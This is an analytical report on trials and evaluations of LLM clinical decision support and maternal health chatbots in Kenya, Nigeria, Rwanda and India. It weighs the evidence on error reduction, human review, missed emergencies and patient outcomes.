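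Experiments may also exaggerate how often doctors copy a machine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that helps with referrals to specialists. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, though it would also fit doctors who mostly ignored the chatbot.

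Reviewers can do harm by overruling good advice. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations as well as 50% of the wrong ones. If nurses reviewed 1,000 recommendations from an AI that is right 90% of the time, at those rates they would reject 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 148 of the 900 right ones. They would reject more wrong recommendations than right ones only if the AI were right less than about 75% of the time.

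This calculation is rough. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, and people would probably reject less advice from a system that was usually right. A wrong rejection may also lead only to a phone call to a colleague, while a wrong acceptance could kill a patient. But the calculation helps explain why reviews of the research disagree, since a human reviewer is most likely to improve on a system that is worse than she is. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI with human involvement does better than either AI or clinicians alone, although it does not pool the results statistically. The trade magazine Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

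### Getting the reviewer to think first

Designers can reduce overreliance on AI in two main ways, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026). They can make people consider the evidence themselves, for example by asking for their judgement before showing the AI's answer, or help people see how reliable the system is by providing explanations or statements of confidence.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a strict version of having people judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. A person and an AI assess the case separately, and if they agree, that decision stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method with ten existing datasets, covering tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice,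 by about 4.5 percentage points overall, and found a larger share of true cases.

Surprisingly, the arrangement was worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement gave the correct answer about 12 percentage points less often than people who saw the AI's advice. The tie-breakers rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, because people and AI tended to make the same mistakes. People who reached a correct answer before seeing wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time. The arrangement still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and people who saw good advice often ignored it.

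The datasets suggest that a clinic would need the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A clinic seeing 40 patients a day would therefore call a colleague 9 to 20 times. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this role to senior staff, who would then spend time only on disputed cases. One experienced clinician could perhaps serve several clinics by telephone, but she would never hear about a case in which the health worker and the AI made the same mistake.

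Changing only the order is cheaper, but there is little evidence that it helps. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested it with 70 US physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those using conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does not show much about how well either order guards against them.

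When physicians entered their three diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A clinician who finds that the AI agrees with her may therefore be seeing her own opinion repeated, so the software should produce its answer before it receives hers.

Showing people reasons for doubt has had disappointing results. Sivaraman and colleagues gave some physicians a list of treatments to avoid instead of a recommendation, hoping to leave them more room to think. These physicians chose optimally only 42.9% of the time, and when the list wrongly included a good treatment, they tended to avoid it. In an earlier study by Jabbour's team, explanations did not significantly improve the accuracy of clinicians who received biased AI predictions. They were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9%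 with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

### A weak reviewer or none?

In a poor clinic, making a hurried clinical officer the official reviewer may give her the blame for the software's errors without making patients much safer. But removing her could still leave patients worse off. The sepsis specialists failed to choose the best treatment in over 40% of cases, yet they did far better than the system would have done alone. In the earlier triage example, a reviewer who caught even 20% of the missed cases would get care to 40 more people a year.

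But if the software is better than the staff, their corrections could do more harm than good. A manager can't tell which situation she is in from someone clicking "approve" on every case. She could find out by giving her staff practice cases that include some wrong recommendations, as the researchers did in Pakistan, and counting how many of the wrong ones they catch and how many good ones they reject. If they catch hardly any, the clinic should treat the software as unsupervised, even if its forms show that someone approved every case.

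## What have trials with health workers in Africa shown?

In some African clinics, an LLM now checks a clinical officer's recorded findings and plans for mistakes. This gives her something like a senior colleague to consult, but nobody more expert than she is checks the LLM. She may recognise a false alarm, but if the LLM misses her mistake, neither she nor the patient is likely to notice.

The best-studied tool of this kind is AI Consult, which belongs to Penda Health, a chain of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi.

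### How AI Consult works

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the tool in detail. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and only about 60% of visits involved the tool. Since January 2025 it has run by itself:

1. The clinical officer types into the patient's electronic record. Whenever she leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications), the record system sends what she has written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's name.
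2. The system also sends instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of how serious a problem must be for each colour of alert.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which she can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before she can continue.
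5. She decides what to do. If she changes her entry, the model reviews it again. If she disagrees, she can leave it as it is.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test showed anaemia. The AI's feedback pointed out the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

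Penda's staff set the alert thresholds by rewriting the tool's instructions. In early tests, any gap in a patient's history triggered a red alert. Penda relaxed this rule because clinicians who see too many alerts begin to ignore them, so some incomplete histories no longer trigger a red alert.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups in its table add up to 39,579.

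To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. They did not know which clinicians had the tool and never met the patients. The table gives results for the main study period, which began on 1 March. Its error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

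| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | about 28% | about 19% |
| Tests | 10% | about 35% | about 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | about 57% | about 49% |

These physicians judged that clinicians still made a treatment error in about half of their visits with the tool, but the physicians often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

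When the tool's last output on treatment was a green tick, physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red. For diagnosis, the figures were 21% and 46%. The colours do help predict errors, and some of the errors found after a green tick may be matters of opinion. But a clinical officer who takes a green tick to mean that her treatment is right will often be wrong, at least in an outside physician's judgement.

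The benefit also depended on a lot of work by Penda's managers. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as in the other group, where the software ran but nobody saw its alerts. Treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached individuals and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits, and the larger reductions in the table come from this period. A clinic that buys the software but can't afford the coaching might get results closer to those of the first month.

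OpenAI, which employed seven of the 18 authors, paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and writing. The blinding of the raters limits how much this could have biased the results, but OpenAI's involvement is still a good reason to want a more independent test. The researchers also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians whose notes an LLM reviews all day may learn to write notes that another LLM rates highly.

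### Two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other. Each group had one death.

The patient who died in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software ran in the background and produced several red alerts, hidden from the clinician, that recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The patient who died in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. Red alerts had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because the case occurred early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

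The reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. They found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. In three other cases, the tool failed to prevent a clinician's mistake, one of which involved a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy.

These reports can't show how often the tool did harm. Staff filed 12 reports for nearly 40,000 visits, while the physician raters found treatment errors in about half of the visits they reviewed.

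### The randomised trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured patient outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Kenya's medical device regulator decided the product was outside its remit.

The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Staff who did not know which group a patient was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14. The trial counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Six Kenyan-registered family physicians, who also did not know the patients'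 groups, judged the cases.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the odds of failure were 1.08 times as high with AI as without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, this odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the AI. However, the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1 (no difference), so the trial did not establish a benefit.

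The paper doesn't explain why the two figures point in opposite directions, but the likeliest reason is that the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics do worse for reasons unrelated to the software, the group with more patients there looks worse too. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

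| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A (sicker patients) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| B (healthier patients) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

Patients with AI do better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of them went to clinic A. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion, so the adjusted figure is fairer. It is also fragile, because the statistical model had to separate the effects of 16 clinics and 103 officers using only 196 failures. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this support is weakened by their method, which pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

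The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Penda already has regular audits and peer review, so a clinic with weaker care might have more to gain.

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The physician panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 11 that it rated as clearly so.

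Even a low rate of bad advice per alert can affect many visits. By the end of the 2025 study, 35% of visits in the AI group still produced a red alert at the first attempt. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If 35% of them produced one red alert and 4.2% of those alerts came with bad advice, clinicians would receive bad advice in almost 5,900 visits a year. This rough estimate combines figures from two studies, and clinicians can reject the advice.

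In the trial, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Only 82 outputs were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice that the panel considered safe and appropriate. These clinicians seem mostly to have ignored good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias, where clinicians accept too much.

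Some may have had reasons they did not write down, such as a drug being out of stock or a patient refusing a test, but these reasons seem unlikely to explain most of the 716 cases.

This review covered only red alerts, so it says little about mistakes that produced a green tick.

### How much the trial can say about rare harm

Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and six deaths). Independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. In the main comparison, 14 patients with AI and 17 without it died or were hospitalised. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the confidence interval was 0.30 to 1.94, so the results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of these events to almost a doubling.

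A common rule of thumb is that if something happens to none of *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*. The reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool among the 4,693 patients in the AI group, so the true rate could be as high as about one patient in 1,560. At 400,000 visits a year, that would be up to 256 people. Nothing suggests that the real figure is close to this, but the trial can't rule it out. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognised any serious harm the tool caused.

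The trial excluded people who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, for whom bad advice could be most dangerous. It also excluded people whom staff could not contact afterwards. The researchers lost track of another 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. The numbers are small, but patients who die or enter hospital may be harder to reach by phone.

The trial provides good evidence against a large and common harm. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations cited in the paper, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

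### A doctor examines the same patients in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM advice in a way the Penda studies could not. The study involved 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Such workers have three years of training and may be the main provider in a rural public clinic.

Each of the 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and then wrote a revised plan. Neither plan affected the patient's care, which came from a physician who examined the patient separately. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Finally, the physician rated the worker's two plans without being told which came after the feedback.

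After getting feedback from the LLM, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and reported an error by the LLM in only 0.5%.

The physicians saw hardly any improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that share by 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The feedback made the expected loss of healthy life smaller for about 18% of patients and larger for 14%. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but the number of useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. There was also slight evidence that the feedback prevented a few of the most harmful plans.

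The feedback also did little to improve laboratory testing. After receiving it, workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. About 49 of the patients screened for anaemia had it. Workers had failed to order a test for about 45 of them before the feedback and 44 after it.

The workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. For that one, the LLM had advised making sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. This odd mistake would be hard to predict from the quality of the advice.

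Abaluck and colleagues used another LLM, GPT-5, to compare each suggestion with the physician's plan. The workers received 3.8 suggested changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. They followed 37% of the first group and 34% of the second, so they barely filtered the advice.

The workers' notes were part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's account of the symptoms and examination, its suggestions about laboratory tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have led away from the physician's plan.

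The comparison has limits. The physicians were not always right, and they missed most of the anaemia cases too. The study took place outside malaria season, and the workers knew that nobody would act on their plans, so they may have taken less care. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That seems a little broad for a study of one early tool in two clinics, but the study gives a ministry good reason to ask for evidence beyond user satisfaction before buying such a tool.

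### Good answers to written questions

LLMs did much better in two other African studies, but neither involved treating patients. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 Rwandan community health workers. Local doctors and nurses answered them, as did five LLMs. Experts then scored the answers to about 500 of the questions on 11 measures, including accuracy, omissions and fit with the local context.

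In English, all five models outscored the clinicians on every measure. The best, Google's Gemini-2, beat the doctors by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. In Kinyarwanda, one model produced unusable answers, while the other four scored only 0.15 points lower on average than in English and still did better than the clinicians. The experts appeared to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers. This preference is partly about style, but the clinicians' short answers also left out important information.

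The researchers had cleaned up the questions first. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 that the health workers submitted, more than a fifth, because they were inaudible, badly structured or lacked information needed for a sound answer. Linguists corrected the transcripts of the rest. A tool in daily use would also receive questions like the rejected ones, and a model that answered them fluently without asking for missing details, such as the patient's age, could be more dangerous than a nurse who asked.

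Rwanda could not afford to have experts check every answer. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each of the country's community health workers asked one question per working day, checking the answers would cost over US$13 million a year, even if checkers were paid a tenth of what the researchers paid their own evaluators.

For *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025) asked 36 doctors, nurses and community health extension workers in Lagos to answer 15 questions from women about pregnancy, newborn care, contraception and sexually transmitted infections. They answered each question once with ChatGPT-3.5 and once without it, giving 1,080 responses. A panel of four clinicians rated the assisted answers higher on every measure. For nurses and community workers, the median score for completeness rose from 3 to 4 out of 5, matching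 the doctors' score.

The assisted answers were also 60% longer, and they were harder to read, at a level suited to readers with some university education. This could be a serious drawback for patients who read poorly. Community workers, who gained the most, were also the least inclined to question the tool. When asked whether they had sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT, they averaged 1.5 on a five-point scale, while doctors averaged 2.7.

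### Why better notes need not mean better outcomes

The Penda trial also found better notes but no clear improvement in specific parts of care. The panel rated notes written with AI as better on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, with odds ratios of about 1.7. But among patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, for example, 17% started treatment in the AI group and 24% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

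Someone who reads a record can judge only what the clinician wrote, and even a complete and consistent note can be wrong about the patient. AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but seldom recorded the answer would appear to make fewer errors once the tool prompted her to record it, even though her patients received the same care.

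The Kano researchers gave the records of 59 patients to academic physicians who had not met them. These reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate fell by 16 percentage points after the feedback. The physicians who had examined the patients found that the rate fell by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the feedback had led to more treatment. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known that a patient would not take the extra drugs.

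Patients' reactions are not a reliable guide either. In the 2025 Penda study, patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some people want an antibiotic for a cold and are content when they get it.

To help patients, good advice also has to lead to a treatment change they can afford and will follow, and some of the benefit may come much later. Treating high blood pressure can prevent a stroke ten years later but will hardly affect how someone feels after 14 days.

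Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of Penda's visits, but treatment failed within two weeks for only about 2% of patients in the trial. If AI Consult reduced failures by 13%, as it did treatment errors, the rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, or roughly three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting that difference would take around 130,000 patients, under the trial's own assumptions about statistical power and how patients of the same clinician resemble each other.

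## Is it safe for health chatbots to answer patients with nobody reading along?

When a chatbot advises a patient directly, no health worker checks the advice before the patient can act on it. Suppose a woman who is eight months pregnant texts a health service that she has had a bad headache since last night and her vision is blurred. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, so she needs care quickly. Her safety depends partly on whether and when a qualified person reads her message.

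Some services have a person write or approve each answer before the patient sees it. Others let the chatbot answer at once and have an expert correct it later. The largest services tend to let AI answer most messages alone and pass only urgent ones to a person.

### A person reads every message first

If a nurse reads each patient's message before a reply goes out, a danger sign goes unaddressed only if she overlooks it or reads it too late. Noora Health, a non-profit that works with hospitals in nine Indian states, runs its WhatsApp service this way. Its staff answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month, mostly about pregnancy and newborns, and software flags the messages that look like emergencies.

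*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of that software. In the first, an LLM with a list of danger signs decided whether a message was an emergency. On a test set of 427 real messages, it missed 64 of 147 emergencies. The version that replaced it in June 2026 translates the message into English, and an LLM identifies which of 184 listed symptoms it mentions. The software then applies fixed rules written by clinicians to decide whether the message is an emergency. This version missed 28 of the 147.

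One message used during development reported that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167. The LLM correctly recognised severe hypertension, which a headache late in pregnancy can also indicate. But the software raised no alarm, because the relevant rule covered only women whom the service had enrolled as high-risk pregnancies, and it had enrolled her under general health. A nurse at Noora Health would still read such a message, but a service without nurses might never catch the error.

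Even here, the human check may be weaker than it looks. Since the launch, nurses have marked 17.8% of the software's flags as false alarms, while clinicians with more time rejected 38% of the flags on the test set, even though its high share of emergencies should have made false alarms rarer. Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch, which may explain part of the gap, but hurried nurses may also be accepting flags they should reject. The report that missed emergencies have not increased is based on the same nurses' judgements.

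The obvious objections to having a person read every answer before the patient sees it are cost and delay. Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *CataractBot*, considered this design for a chatbot at an eye hospital in Bangalore but rejected it because hospital staff persuaded them that patients who had to wait would telephone repeatedly or search the internet instead.

Cost may be the smaller problem with checking every answer. A doctor in their study said that checking an answer took him 15 to 20 seconds. At that speed, checking 10,000 answers a day would take 42 to 56 hours, or five to seven people working eight-hour shifts. At a minute per answer, it would take 21 people. A large service might be able to pay for a glance at every answer, though that may not catch much. If the woman with the headache writes at midnight and the nurse starts at eight, an instant message telling her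 to go to hospital would be safer than an answer held until morning.

### The chatbot answers and an expert corrects it later

The eye hospital's chatbot, CataractBot, answers patients and relatives before and after cataract surgery:

1. The user types a question, records it or taps a suggested one.
2. The software searches documents chosen by hospital staff, and an LLM writes an answer in about nine seconds. A question mark shows that nobody has verified it. If the documents contain no answer, the user gets an "I don't know" message.
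3. The surgeon receives the question and answer and taps "yes" or "no". A coordinator does the same for practical questions. If three hours pass, a second expert receives them too.
4. An expert who taps "no" types a correction. The software merges it into a new answer, which the user receives with a green tick.

*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) followed 318 users for 24 weeks. The experts took an average of 160 minutes to verify an answer, almost the same as in the smaller pilot, and corrected 14.8% of the medical answers. About two thirds of those corrections added missing information, and only about 8% fixed a factual mistake. Only five answers contained invented information. In one of them, the chatbot falsely told a patient who had typed only "Reports?" that the surgical team already had his test results.

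The answers also improved because a senior surgeon added approved corrections to the documents. Experts accepted 66% of the answers in the first four weeks and 85% in the last four.

These are good results, but the conditions were unusually easy. The chatbot covered one common operation, 87% of the messages were in English, and seven experts shared about 11 answers a day. The experts also made mistakes. In the pilot, the senior surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and three users received it. Doctors disagreed about whether patients should wait ten days or two weeks before washing their hair, so the chatbot gave out both answers.

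For the woman with the headache, the dangerous period would be the two hours and forty minutes before the expert checks the chatbot's answer. If that answer says headaches are common in pregnancy and suggests rest, she may be asleep when the correction arrives. CataractBot sorted messages into medical questions, practical questions and small talk, but had no faster route for urgent ones. One relative in the pilot said an answer about eye drops due every two hours was useless if it took longer than two hours to arrive.

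ASHABot, built on the same software, relies on experts who are busier and less qualified. It serves India's ASHAs, volunteer community health workers with three to four weeks of initial training, so its answers still reach patients through a health worker. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) reports a 107-day test in Rajasthan with 20 ASHAs and 15 auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training. The chatbot forwarded a question to the nurse-midwives only when it could not find an answer, and it needed replies from at least three of them.

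The chatbot forwarded 264 questions to nurse-midwives, who reached a joint answer to 19. An individual reply took 31 hours on average and a joint answer took 59, by which time the ASHA (a community health worker) had usually asked someone else. The nurse-midwives received no pay for the extra work, and some worried that a wrong or missing answer would be held against them. They also lacked context, and for some questions about a medicine's dose, they were not told whether the patient was the mother or the baby.

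The chatbot answered about 1,350 other clinical questions without sending them to anyone. In a test before the launch, field workers judged 9 of its 299 answers inaccurate. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,350 would have been wrong. The research team monitored the chats, but an ordinary service might not. ASHAs also said they were more inclined to believe the chatbot than their nurse-midwife if the two disagreed. Passing on only the questions that the software can't answer doesn't protect against a confident wrong answer. If an ASHA asked about the headache and the chatbot found a passage on ordinary discomforts of pregnancy, no nurse-midwife would see the question.

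### AI answers alone and passes on the urgent messages

PROMPTS, run by the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, works on a far larger scale. It sends free text messages to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions, and it works even on basic phones. It began as a checklist that community health workers went through with women after birth, according to *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions*. Home visits required too many staff, so it became a text service with a help desk supported by clinicians.

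At first the help desk received about 100 questions a day, according to IDRC, a Canadian research funder. A few people could read all of those. When volume reached 4,000 to 5,000 a day, answering in order of arrival would have left urgent messages waiting behind questions about diet, according to a Jacaranda paper for the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Jacaranda therefore used AI to rank the messages, and later to answer many of them. MIT Solve now puts the volume at over 15,000 a day.

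A message goes through these steps:

1. The software identifies its topic and urgency.
2. If it seems routine, an AI tool writes an answer and another scores it. Jay Patel of Jacaranda told Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS* that the mother receives the answer only if it scores at least 90%.
3. If it seems urgent, the draft goes to the help desk. A trained agent replies or calls the woman and can refer her to a hospital.
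4. Staff call again two days after she has been treated.

*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, a randomised trial, reports that AI answers about 86% of questions on its own. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funds Jacaranda, puts the share at about 70% and says about a dozen nurses handle the other 30% of the 10,000 to 12,000 daily questions. Urgent messages do reach a person, but each nurse has 250 to 300 questions a day, which leaves less than two minutes for each in an eight-hour shift.

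PROMPTS has received a message about a headache like the one in the example. AWS, which supplies Jacaranda's cloud computing, describes a mother with a history of stillbirth who wrote about severe headaches and blurred vision. The software flagged her message as urgent, and the help desk contacted her. The system worked as it should in this case, but a success story from a supplier doesn't show how often the system fails.

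### How many urgent messages does it miss?

The accuracy figures from Jacaranda and its partners don't show whether this is safe. Patel told the Rockefeller Foundation that the AI classifies a question's type and urgency with 90–93% accuracy. IDRC reports that Jacaranda estimates errors in 30% of cases, and says danger signs appear in 7%. If 7% of messages contain one, software that labelled every message "not urgent" would be right about urgency 93% of the time while missing every danger sign.

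Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, tested the ranking system that Jacaranda introduced in June 2022. In preliminary field tests, it was about 17% more accurate than before at predicting high-risk conditions and cut the help desk's workload by about 12%. Without knowing the starting accuracy, a reader can't tell from the 17% improvement how many high-risk women the system missed.

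At 12,000 messages a day, 840 (7%) would contain danger signs. Missing 5% of those would mean 42 missed messages a day, and missing 19%, as Noora Health's newer software did in its test, would mean about 160. None of the women who sent them would get a call from a nurse, though some would still get good advice, because the tool that writes the answer may tell them to go to hospital.

IDRC says a person takes over if the mother is dissatisfied with an answer. That should help when the AI has misunderstood her question, but not when it wrongly tells her that her headache is normal and she is relieved to hear it.

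The Rockefeller Foundation reports that women enrolled in PROMPTS are 20% more likely to complete at least four prenatal visits, at a cost of US$0.74 per mother. At these visits, a nurse can measure blood pressure and may find pre-eclampsia before the woman thinks of texting about a headache. But the trial tested reminders, health messages, the help desk and feedback to clinics as one package, so it can't show whether the automated answers are safe.

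### What tests before launch have found

A developer can measure missed emergencies before any patient uses the system. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, did this for an Indian WhatsApp assistant that answers women directly. Experts wrote 150 patient profiles and labelled 90 of them as needing care immediately or the same day. The team then turned the profiles into questions. The table shows the results alongside Noora Health's.

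| System | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Noora Health, first version | 64 of 147 (44%) | 44 of 280 (16%) |
| Noora Health, newer version | 28 of 147 (19%) | 73 of 280 (26%) |
| Jha and colleagues' assistant | 12 of 90 (13%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |

The assistant's better score doesn't prove it is the better system, because Noora Health used real messages, and clinicians there disagreed about 17% of them. Of the assistant's 12 misses, only two were among the 45 most urgent cases, and the other ten concerned same-day care.

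The team also ran the assistant on 781 real questions from women. It sent a fixed reply to 17 of them, and experts agreed with all four of its emergency replies. But checking those 17 could not reveal emergencies among the other 764. Clinics can miss cases in the same way when they examine only the patients whom software flags.

Experts then rated 59 of the assistant's ordinary answers. They found serious factual problems in two, one of which treated slow fetal growth as possibly normal. They found no serious safety problems, though with only 59 answers the true rate could be as high as 6%. This is fairly good evidence that most routine answers are harmless, but much weaker evidence about rare emergencies that the assistant mistakes for routine questions.

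To spot emergencies, one of the assistant's rules looks for "severe headache" followed by "vision". To avoid false alarms when someone denies a symptom, the software ignores a match if a word such as "not" appears in the 50 characters before it. The rule would therefore miss a woman who writes "I could not sleep, severe headache and blurred vision". A second check, which compares the message's meaning with 22 descriptions of emergencies, might still catch her message, and so might the LLM that writes the answer.

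If the software did flag her case, she would receive an expert-written message telling her to seek emergency care. In the tested version, these messages were all in English, though some users write in Hindi or Assamese. Jha and colleagues recommended translating them. A small pilot with real users has since begun.

A Nigerian evaluation found that efforts to improve a chatbot can make it more dangerous. HelpMum, an organisation that runs WhatsApp chatbots on maternal health and vaccination, trained a general LLM further on each subject. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) compared the resulting models with the original on 200 questions, 100 per subject. Two physicians rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

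The number of critical problems flagged fell from 14 to 7 on maternal health but rose from 13 to 38 on vaccination, where many of the new problems involved bad advice about keeping vaccines cold. The most likely reason is the training material. Clinicians had prepared about a third of the maternal health examples, while another LLM had produced 89% of the vaccination examples from web pages.

Yet the physicians' overall preference scores for the two vaccination models were almost equal (4.16 and 4.14 out of 5). An organisation that asked its doctors only which chatbot they preferred would have had no reason to hold back the worse one. Both raters worked for HelpMum and co-authored the study, so they might have favoured its models, which makes the poor vaccination result more convincing. The study's larger weakness is that LLMs wrote the questions and no patients took part.

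### What a rating of one answer leaves out

Experts usually rate a single, clear question and its answer, but a real exchange often depends on a follow-up question. A nurse who hears that a pregnant woman has a headache would ask how many weeks pregnant she is and whether anyone has measured her blood pressure. CataractBot couldn't hold such a conversation. When an expert asked a user for a missing detail and the user supplied it, the chatbot often treated the reply as a new question and answered "I don't know" again.

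A text service also can't examine the patient, and much triage depends on examination. *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on triage in Kinyarwanda, notes that WHO's 83-page manual on emergency triage relies on signs found by examining the patient and never mentions telephones or text messages. A developer therefore can't simply copy the manual's rules into a chatbot.

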